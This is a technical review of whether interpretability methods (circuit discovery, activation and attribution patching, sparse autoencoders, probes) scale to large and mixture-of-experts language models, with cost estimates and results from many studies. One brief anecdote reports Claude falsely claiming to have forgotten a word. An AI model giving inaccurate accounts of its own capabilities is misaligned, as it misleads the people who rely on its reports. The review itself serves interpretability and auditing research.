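Guessing gives 25 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model did a little better when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to choose the right letter. It also failed at questions that needed no knowledge, such as picking out a given word from four options.

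Size may not be the underlying reason that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared late. Lieberum and colleagues thought the cause was probably that such questions are rare in the training text, not that the ability is hard to learn. By 2026, researchers were looking for multiple-choice circuits in models with only half a billion parameters, so a behaviour missing from one generation of small models may be present in the next.

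#### Finding the components

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, or 5,200 components in all. The score of each possible next token is nearly a sum of their separate contributions, so the researchers could calculate every component's direct effect without running the model again for each one:

$$\Delta_f(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is the component's output on the prompt $p$, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is a scaling factor. The researchers then subtracted the component's average effect on the four letters from its effect on each one. If a head adds 3 points to B and 1 point to each of the others, the average is 1.5, so its net effect on B is 1.5.

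Over 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1 per cent of all components, accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues tested these 45 components by activation patching. They ran the model on one question but replaced these components' activations with those from another question that had a different answer. The model then mostly chose the letter that was right for the other question.

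The heads fall roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. A second group attends to all four letters about equally, a third attends mostly to one fixed letter, and the fourth seems to amplify an answer the model has already reached. A head that always favours B can't solve the task in general, so only some of the parts behind Chinchilla's ability generalise.

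Other heads, earlier in the network, appear to gather information from the text of the right answer and pass it to the correct-letter heads. The researchers had only preliminary evidence for this part of the circuit, and they did not study how Chinchilla identifies the right answer.

#### Finding out what the heads represent

The researchers next asked what information the correct-letter heads use. They could compress the varying part of each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on the task. In this small space, the keys for A, B, C and D sat near the corners of a tetrahedron. This suggested a simple explanation in which the heads represent a position in a list, such as "second item", and attend to the letter at that position.

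The researchers tested the explanation by changing the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or using different punctuation between the answers made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed description recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct-letter heads hardly seemed to contribute. So the heads seem to represent position in a list to some extent, but also something specific to the usual letters. The researchers doubted that their short written description of the heads would predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

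Finding the important components was easier than explaining them. The analysis still took a lot of manual work, and some results conflicted. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them one at a time, possibly because later parts of the model compensated. The study is good evidence that methods developed on small models can run on a model with 70 billion parameters and find components that affect its output. It can't show that a small model's circuit recurs in a large one, because the smaller Chinchilla models had no working circuit to compare.

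### Olah's curve

Small networks might be harder to read than large ones. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a curve Olah drew of how readable models are as they become stronger. Readability starts high for models as simple as a linear regression, then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as the concepts become clearer, until models reach about human level. Olah guessed that stronger models would use concepts that are precise but alien to people, making them less readable again.

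The low stretch is called the "Valley of Confused Abstractions". Christiano doubted that it exists in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. If Olah was right, researchers who start with small networks may spend years trying to resolve confusion that would disappear in larger ones.

In a later comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah described the curve as a vague intuition from a talk in about 2017 and said people shouldn't take it too seriously. He based it on informal observations of image models. He found a classifier of handwritten digits easy to understand with no hidden layer, but very hard with one. AlexNet was noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still.

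Olah listed other possible causes. Small models may overfit, memorising peculiarities of their training images, or they may have more superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision. Nanda thought the curve was wrong for language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The network that adds modulo 113 is another exception. One commenter suggested that clean algorithms are well suited to separate symbols such as words and numbers, whereas an image model must use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

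#### A test on nine vision networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured readability with human participants. They randomly picked at least 84 units, usually single feature maps, from each of nine networks ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million).

Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should usually choose correctly, while someone guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The example images were photographs in one version of the task and feature visualisations in another. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks and formed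 the main dataset.

People were right about 80 per cent of the time when given photographs as examples, and most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million did not raise people's average accuracy. Feature visualisations helped people less than photographs did in every network where the researchers tried them.

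The 80 per cent also came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs on two networks, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to the level of guessing. People had recognised what activates a unit most strongly but understood its general behaviour poorly.

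This counts against the rising part of Olah's curve. Olah placed GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, on that part. The later networks classify images more accurately, so they should have scored higher if readability kept rising towards human level. The study provides no evidence about the valley because it included no network weaker than GoogLeNet.

The test also covers only a 13-fold range of sizes and treats each unit as if it stood for one feature. If larger networks store clear features in directions that cross many units, it would miss them. Averages can also hide differences within a network. In the two networks trained on the larger collection of images, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on less data. Christiano worried that the gap between a network's easiest and hardest parts widens as it grows, and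 equal averages don't refute that.

### What it means for two circuits to match

Before researchers can say whether a circuit recurs, they have to decide what counts as the same circuit. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 to do the same job in two models. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

- They do the same thing (functional).
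- They form at the same stage of training (developmental).
- They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth (positional).
- They connect to other parts in the same way (relational).
- They occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations (configurational).

Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary. Induction heads match at least roughly in the first four ways, which makes them an unusually strong case of universality.

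Trott tested the framework on a simpler part, heads that attend to the previous token, like the one an induction head relies on. The test used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text, at sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each head and sentence, Trott averaged the share of attention that each token after the first gives to the token before it.

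Heads of this kind appeared in all four model sizes after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had seen roughly 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest such head in every model at every stage explained 95 per cent of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads were more specialised.

The head's location was much less regular. In the smallest model, it appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. An auditor could therefore expect a new model of this family to have a previous-token head, but would have to search for it, even if the model had the same design and training text as an earlier one.

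Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. The largest model had 410 million parameters, and attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do. Trott presented this as a minimum test, because if nothing matched here, there would be little hope for more complicated circuits.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers have started to test directly whether circuits found in a small model can help find circuits in a larger one. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first score how much each attention head and MLP in a small model matters for a task. They then use a table of weights to convert these scores into scores for the parts of a larger model. They train this table to preserve the large model's usual answers when its low-scoring parts receive activations from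 a misleading prompt.

They measure success by keeping increasing numbers of the highest-scoring parts and averaging how much of the model's performance these parts recover. The results below are for a multiple-choice task. "Direct" means that the researchers scored the large model's own parts. The last column gives the transferred circuit's improvement over the random one as a share of the direct circuit's improvement.

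| Small to large model | Random | Transferred | Direct | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

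Shao and colleagues report higher recovery rates, such as 50 per cent for the step from 1 to 8 billion parameters, because they divide the transferred score by the direct one without subtracting the random score. By that measure, a random circuit would already recover about 25 per cent. The result for the step from 1 to 3 billion parameters looks excellent because the direct method did poorly on the 3-billion-parameter model. The transferred circuits did about equally well in all three Llama pairs.

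The small model's scores contain useful information. In the step from 1 to 3 billion parameters, shuffling these scores lowered the results to or near the random level on most of the six tasks. A simple rule that matched layers by depth did no better than chance. But training the table also requires many experiments on the large model, so the predictions don't come from the small model alone.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. Circuits in Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters overlapped by 0.67 to 0.82 on three tasks, with the highest overlap for modular arithmetic. Overlaps between different model families were mostly lower. The Llama figures are surprisingly high, given that circuits for variants of one task in a single model overlapped by only 0.30 to 0.66 in the other study. But the two studies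 used different methods. The Llama study first paired up features whose activations were correlated, so its scores depend on how good that pairing was.

A circuit can also make up a smaller share of a larger model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit for one task contained 29 to 32 per cent of the connections in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but only 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in one with 1.4 billion. The larger model's circuit still kept 83 to 94 per cent of the full model's accuracy, but its next-token probabilities matched the full model's less closely than in the smaller model. A small circuit that gets the answer right may therefore leave out more of what the model computes when the model is large.

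*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that three models of the same size, about 1 billion parameters, but with different architectures used different circuits for the same tasks. If this is also true of models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit found in Llama 3 would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis. The paper suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead. One may be when circuits form during training, since the simple circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of the training tokens in all three models, which fits Trott's result.

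#### One list of features for four models

Features seem to match across models better than circuits do. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for four models of about 1 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which translate between its activations and the shared list. The shared autoencoder explained 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate autoencoders.

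On average, about 59 of the 128 most active features for a given piece of text were the same in all four models. Training encouraged this overlap by penalising failures to reconstruct one model's activations from another's features. Ognev and colleagues did not train the features to have the same meaning in every model, but descriptions written for one model often fitted the others. With the list of features frozen, they could also add a model released later, Hunyuan-1.8B, about as accurately as with an autoencoder of its own. However, most features had no clear description to transfer. Only about 11 per cent of the pairings between a shared description and a model passed the researchers' clarity test.

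The models were less similar in what the features do. Scores for how well a description fitted the inputs that activate a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for whether changing the feature had the expected effect on the output correlated at only about 0.4. An auditor could reuse some of the labels but would still have to test how each model uses the feature. The four models are also about the same size, so the experiment does not show whether a model with 70 billion parameters would fit the same list.

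## What it costs to apply a method to a large model

If circuits don't carry over between models, researchers have to analyse each large model from scratch, and the cost depends heavily on the method. Olah's condition on scaling rules out only effort that grows exponentially, but a method whose cost grows much more slowly can still be too expensive for anyone to use.

### Counting the runs in activation patching

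Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every activation it replaces. The total compute is therefore the number of activations replaced times the compute per run, and both increase with the size of the model.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, or 12 × (12 + 1) = 156 parts. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 80 × (64 + 1) = 5,200 parts. To find out which parts pass information to which others, a researcher has to test pairs of parts, and $n$ parts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs at each token position. This is an upper limit, since heads in the same layer can't pass information to each other.

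| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | 5,200 |
| Pairs, at most | 12,090 | 13.5 million |
| Neurons, over 1,024 tokens | 38 million | 2.7 billion |
| Relative cost of one run | 1 | about 600 |

Testing every part once is about 20,000 times as expensive in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small, and testing every pair about 670,000 times.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, treating each neuron at each token as a separate part. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as running it on that token, and Chinchilla was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Without shortcuts, patching every neuron on a single prompt would take roughly two-thirds as much compute as training the whole model, and most findings need many prompts.

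Even testing parts in pairs may not be enough, because the effect of one part can depend on which others are switched off. Disabling the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, for example, caused backup heads to take over. Testing every combination of 156 parts would take about $10^{47}$ runs, so the exponential growth Olah wanted to avoid already makes exhaustive testing impossible for a small language model.

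Lieberum and colleagues reduced the work on Chinchilla by patching only the 45 parts with the largest direct effects. Choosing parts this way undervalues those that act through other parts. One head in layer 24 had an unusually large effect when patched, mainly because it supplies information to the heads that pick the right letter. If its direct effect had been a little smaller, they would not have patched it.

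### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the result of each replacement instead of running it:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a part's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is its activation on the other prompt, and $M$ is a score for the model's answer. The method needs three passes instead of 2.7 billion runs. Two are forward passes, one for each prompt, and the third is a backward pass, which gives the gradient $\partial M / \partial a$ for every part.

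The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes the formula miss an important part of the model.

The first involves attention, which follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 100 per cent. If a head gives a token 99.8 per cent of its attention and the replacement would reduce this to 12 per cent, the gradient predicts a drop of about 2 percentage points when the real drop is 88. Kramár and colleagues solve this by computing the new attention exactly and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards. For all the heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

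The second is cancellation. A part might raise the score by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To counter such cancellations, the researchers repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the results. In Chinchilla this would take 80 backward passes, still far fewer than 2.7 billion runs.

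Overestimates do little harm, because researchers usually check the top candidates by patching them one by one, but an underestimated part never reaches the list of candidates. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining parts to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any they missed. They tested this on models with up to 12 billion parameters, where attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried.

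### How accurate the estimates are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. The task seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. Errors were 15 to 22 per cent for the indirect-object task and 42 to 69 per cent for recalling facts. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 by the estimate would have missed it.

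Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a term for the curve of the graph:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change $a' - a$, and $H$ contains the rates at which the gradients change. The correction lowered the error from 20 to 8 per cent on the indirect-object task in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one lowered the error to 4 per cent. On factual recall in the same model, the five-step version lowered it only from 53 to 49 per cent.

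The correction also uses up some of the computation saved, because it needs a separate calculation for each part. It took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) per task on the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. An older method of similar accuracy would have taken about 25 GPU-days. Researchers can reduce the computation further by correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. In GPT-2, this kept 97 per cent of the benefit with 28 per cent of the computation.

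In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of a model's parts exactly and use the errors in the estimates for that sample to correct the other estimates. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.04 too low, they add 0.04 to all the others. On a model with 9 billion parameters, this gave an average error 17 to 26 per cent lower than using the same compute to check the largest estimates. The correction also helped on a model with 32 billion.

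The gains are larger when researchers study many prompts of the same kind, because attribution patching's estimate for a given head tends to be wrong in the same way each time. For completing factual statements, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in each head's average effect by 75 to 79 per cent. This is promising because the curvature correction did little for factual recall, although the two papers used different models and measured error differently. Zhang and colleagues project that the computation saved will offset the extra measurements within a few thousand prompts.

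The compute needed to find important heads and neurons is no longer a strong argument against working on large models. A researcher can screen all of them with little more compute than it takes to run the model, then use the rest to check the results. But the screening can still miss important ones, and an auditor looking for a rare danger can't easily tell how much that matters.

### The size of a sparse autoencoder

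Patching a neuron shows that it matters but not what it represents, and many neurons represent several things. A sparse autoencoder looks for clearer units. It has an encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector $x$, and a decoder, which adds the features up again to rebuild the vector:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

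Here $F$ is the number of features, $e_i$ is the pattern that the encoder looks for, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b_i$ and $c$ are adjustable offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder describes each vector with only a few of them. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

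Every feature needs one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. If the activation vectors have $D$ entries, the autoencoder has about $2FD$ weights. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 features. The company hasn't disclosed the width of the model's activations, but with an assumed width of 8,192 the calculation is

$$2 \times 33{,}554{,}432 \times 8{,}192 \approx 550 \text{ billion}$$

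Describing one layer of one model this way takes nearly eight times as many weights as the whole of Chinchilla has. Covering 80 such layers would take about 44 trillion weights. Training compute also grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Anthropic researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Many people doubted that the method would be affordable for a model anyone used. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in production at the time. They trained three autoencoders, or dictionaries, on the layer halfway through the model:

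| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Dead features were those that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features, which means much of the extra compute was wasted. Some of the dead features may have been extremely rare instead. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

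All three dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. That was enough to find many recognisable features, but it left up to 35 per cent of the variation unexplained.

Templeton and colleagues also measured how the loss changed with compute. With the best number of features and training steps for each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute lowered it by about the same percentage. If the first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 10 per cent, for example, a hundredfold increase cuts it by 19 per cent. The researchers could therefore use smaller runs to plan the largest one, but each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. A lower loss is also only a rough sign of a better dictionary, because nobody has a direct measure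 of how well the features describe the model.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they had studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Their suggestions included dividing the autoencoder into sections and running only the relevant ones, and finding ways to learn rare features from less text.

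Rare features are a particular concern for auditors. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary before they get features of their own. A dictionary of practical size will therefore cover common topics first, and a rule that applies only in very unusual circumstances may be among the last things it captures.

### What the public suites cost

Anthropic left the units off some of its graphs, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the Claude dictionaries took. Google DeepMind has published more about *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite of more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of two open models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The project took about 15 per cent as much compute as training the larger model, and its researchers saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations. The autoencoders have over 30 million features between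 them, fewer than Anthropic's largest dictionary had for a single layer.

The figure of 15 per cent doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate, because it covers a useful but incomplete set of features, and Google DeepMind was not trying to find them all. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford to spend a similar share of that on an audit, but most academic groups could not.

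Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the approach to the Gemma 3 family, whose largest model has 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage and training over 1 trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as that model has. The parameter count is this high partly because the researchers trained several versions for each layer, with different numbers of features and levels of sparsity.

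Tools that follow a computation from layer to layer need even more computing resources. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For a model with 80 layers, this requires 80 + 79 + … + 1 = 3,240 sets of decoder weights, compared with 80 if each layer had its own transcoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release, describe software that skips inactive features to keep compute roughly proportional to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the others, they trained dictionaries that span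 four selected layers.

Other public collections have similar limits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used ready-made transcoders for models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the cross-layer ones among them were for models with 1 and 2 billion.

In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, with autoencoders for every layer of seven models. For the model with 27 billion parameters, one set of autoencoders has about 82,000 features in each of 64 layers. By the same arithmetic, that makes about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself has. Yet each layer gets less than a tenth as many features as the smallest Claude dictionary had. Nearly all the autoencoders had a negligible number of dead features, partly because of an extra penalty during training, so this waste seems avoidable, at least for dictionaries of this size.

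The largest model in the release has 35 billion parameters, but training dictionaries for it takes fewer resources than its size suggests. It is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. Its activations have 2,048 entries, compared with 5,120 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The resources a dictionary needs depend on that width and not directly on the model's total number of parameters, so a dictionary of a given size has fewer weights for the larger model.

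### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

Researchers can study much larger models if they limit themselves to one or a few layers. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). It later did the same for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

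The first difficulty with a model of this size is collecting the activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that the company needed activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. Collecting them at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year. Specialised open-source software for running large models is much faster, but it gains speed by joining unrelated texts and cutting long ones into pieces. Goodfire had to modify such software to copy the activations without slowing the model down. It then had to work out which token each activation belonged to.

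The modified system processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten of these machines finished the job in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $1,400, not counting the engineers' time or the training of the autoencoder. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, whereas the text of a token takes only a few bytes.

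A single layer can therefore be studied even in a model with a trillion parameters. Full coverage has so far reached only much smaller models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). That is 80 times as many as the largest model in *Qwen-Scope*.

### Naming the features and tracing the circuits

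The features in a new dictionary have no labels. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 100 years of full-time work to label the 12 million live features in the largest Claude dictionary, so researchers use language models to label nearly all of them.

To describe a feature, researchers usually show a language model some passages in which the feature is active and ask for a short description. They then check the description. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the model could use its description to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a shuffled list. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one under study, rate from 0 to 3 how well passages matched a description.

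Using a language model to label features is affordable. If each feature takes 5,000 tokens of reading and writing, and a million tokens cost a dollar, labelling 12 million features costs about $60,000. This supports Christiano's view that machines could take over steps that people once did by hand. But a label describes when a feature is active, and an auditor also needs to know what the model does with that feature.

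Understanding a circuit still takes a lot of skilled work. Gao and colleagues needed about a day per circuit even in small models they had trained to be readable. Ordinary models are harder, and much of the circuit studied in Chinchilla remained unexplained after considerable manual effort. Even at one day each, 10,000 circuits would take a researcher about 40 years. Nobody knows how many circuits a large language model has, or whether it divides neatly into circuits at all.

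Researchers have also begun to automate this work. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of individual weights, a language model proposed explanations and a program tested them, but most weights still lacked a reliable description. More computing power would let the system try more explanations, but that helps only if a short explanation exists.

Templeton and colleagues expected the number of features and circuits to remain a problem even if researchers solved all the others. They hoped that models have some larger structure that would let people understand groups of features together. The curve circuits had such a structure, since one explanation covered ten orientations, but researchers have found nothing as convenient for a language model as a whole.

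### Probes and steering vectors

Some methods need so little compute that the size of the model hardly matters. A probe that detects one property from activations of width 8,192 has 8,193 parameters, one for each entry plus an offset. The large Claude dictionary would have about 67 million times as many. A steering vector has 8,192 numbers, and researchers can compute one by averaging the activations on each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

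The model still has to process the examples, which takes longer for a larger model, but there are few of them. A thousand examples of 200 tokens each come to 200,000 tokens, which one machine would process in about 14 seconds at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking. Collecting and labelling the examples takes far longer, and that work is much the same for a model of any size.

The drawback of probes is that someone has to decide what to look for and find examples of it. Each new property needs a new set of examples, whereas a dictionary takes a lot of resources to build but only has to be built once, and it yields millions of features. Researchers can then usually find a relevant feature with only a prompt or two. The better choice therefore depends on how many questions they have about a model and whether they know what those questions are. Probes clearly take fewer resources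 for a few known risks, but they offer little help with a problem that nobody has anticipated.

Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, though it can't do this. One of the features active just before the answer represented internal conflicts and dilemmas, which the researchers had not thought to look for. When they increased that feature's activation, Claude repeated the word and said that it could not forget it.

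They also compared the two approaches directly in a few cases, by building simple directions from the same few examples they had used to find a feature. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them, and most didn't steer the model as intended. But the comparison favoured the dictionary, because it had learned from a huge amount of text and the simple directions came from only a few examples. A fairer test would spend some of what a dictionary costs on collecting more examples for the simple directions.

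## Changing architectures and restricted access

A probe or a dictionary fits only the model that researchers trained it on, and developers replace their models every few months. Researchers can train new tools with the same method if the new model has the same design, but the method may not work on a different design.

The standard network architecture has changed several times. Barez and colleagues trace modern work on the insides of networks to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised what AlexNet's filters had learned. In 2015 and 2016, researchers studied recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Transformers appeared in 2017 and became the standard for most language tasks. When Olah wrote the requirement in 2021, the typical language model was a dense transformer,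 which uses all its parameters for every token.

### The leading open models of 2026

Developers have since changed most parts of that design. A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP in a layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model card for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 896 experts per layer, of which the router picks 16, so the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from another Chinese developer, describes a model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

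Attention has changed too, because comparing every token with every earlier one takes too much computation in long texts. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size, and only 24 use full attention, which can access every earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the most common ratio among 2026 models was about one full-attention layer in four. Upstage's Solar Open 2 also has one full-attention layer after every three of Kimi's linear layers (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*). DeepSeek-V4 instead uses layers that compress the stored record of several tokens into one entry. An attention weight in those layers applies to a group of tokens, so a researcher can't tell from it which word mattered.

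These designs also change quickly. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten that appeared in three weeks of January and February. DeepSeek-V4 came out in April, and by September the *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) listed a successor, V4.1-Flash, with separate encoder and decoder blocks and an added memory component.

### Routing to experts

A circuit is harder to identify when a model uses different parts for different tokens. There are about $7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to pick 16 experts out of 896. Most of these combinations will never occur, but a circuit found on one sentence may depend on experts that a similar sentence doesn't use.

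Routing also complicates activation patching. Barez and colleagues point out that a patch in one layer may make later layers choose different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from that of the change in experts. A researcher could hold the choice of experts fixed, but would then miss any effect that works through routing. Attribution patching also misses changes in which experts are chosen, because it relies on gradients. An expert that narrowly missed selection contributes nothing to the output, so the gradient doesn't reflect the effect of raising its score enough to select it.

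Experts may, however, be easier to interpret than ordinary MLPs. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained probes on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. Probes on experts did better than probes on dense models, most clearly when limited to one neuron. The advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Probes did better on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, than on a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

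However, the comparison favoured the experts. For each concept, the researchers kept the result from the best expert in the best layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 candidates, whereas a dense model has one MLP per layer. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. The study is good evidence that these models contain some very clear neurons, but weaker evidence about how clear the typical neuron is.

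Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, took a different approach to the same Qwen model. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers. Since the output of an expert layer is a weighted sum, the activation of an active feature splits exactly into one part per expert:

$$f_i = b_i + \sum_j g_j \,(e_i \cdot u_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is the router's weight for it, and $e_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's pattern and offset for the feature. An expert with a weight of 0.2 whose output matches the pattern with a strength of 6 contributes 1.2. Another with a weight of 0.3 and a match strength of 1 contributes only 0.3, despite its larger weight.

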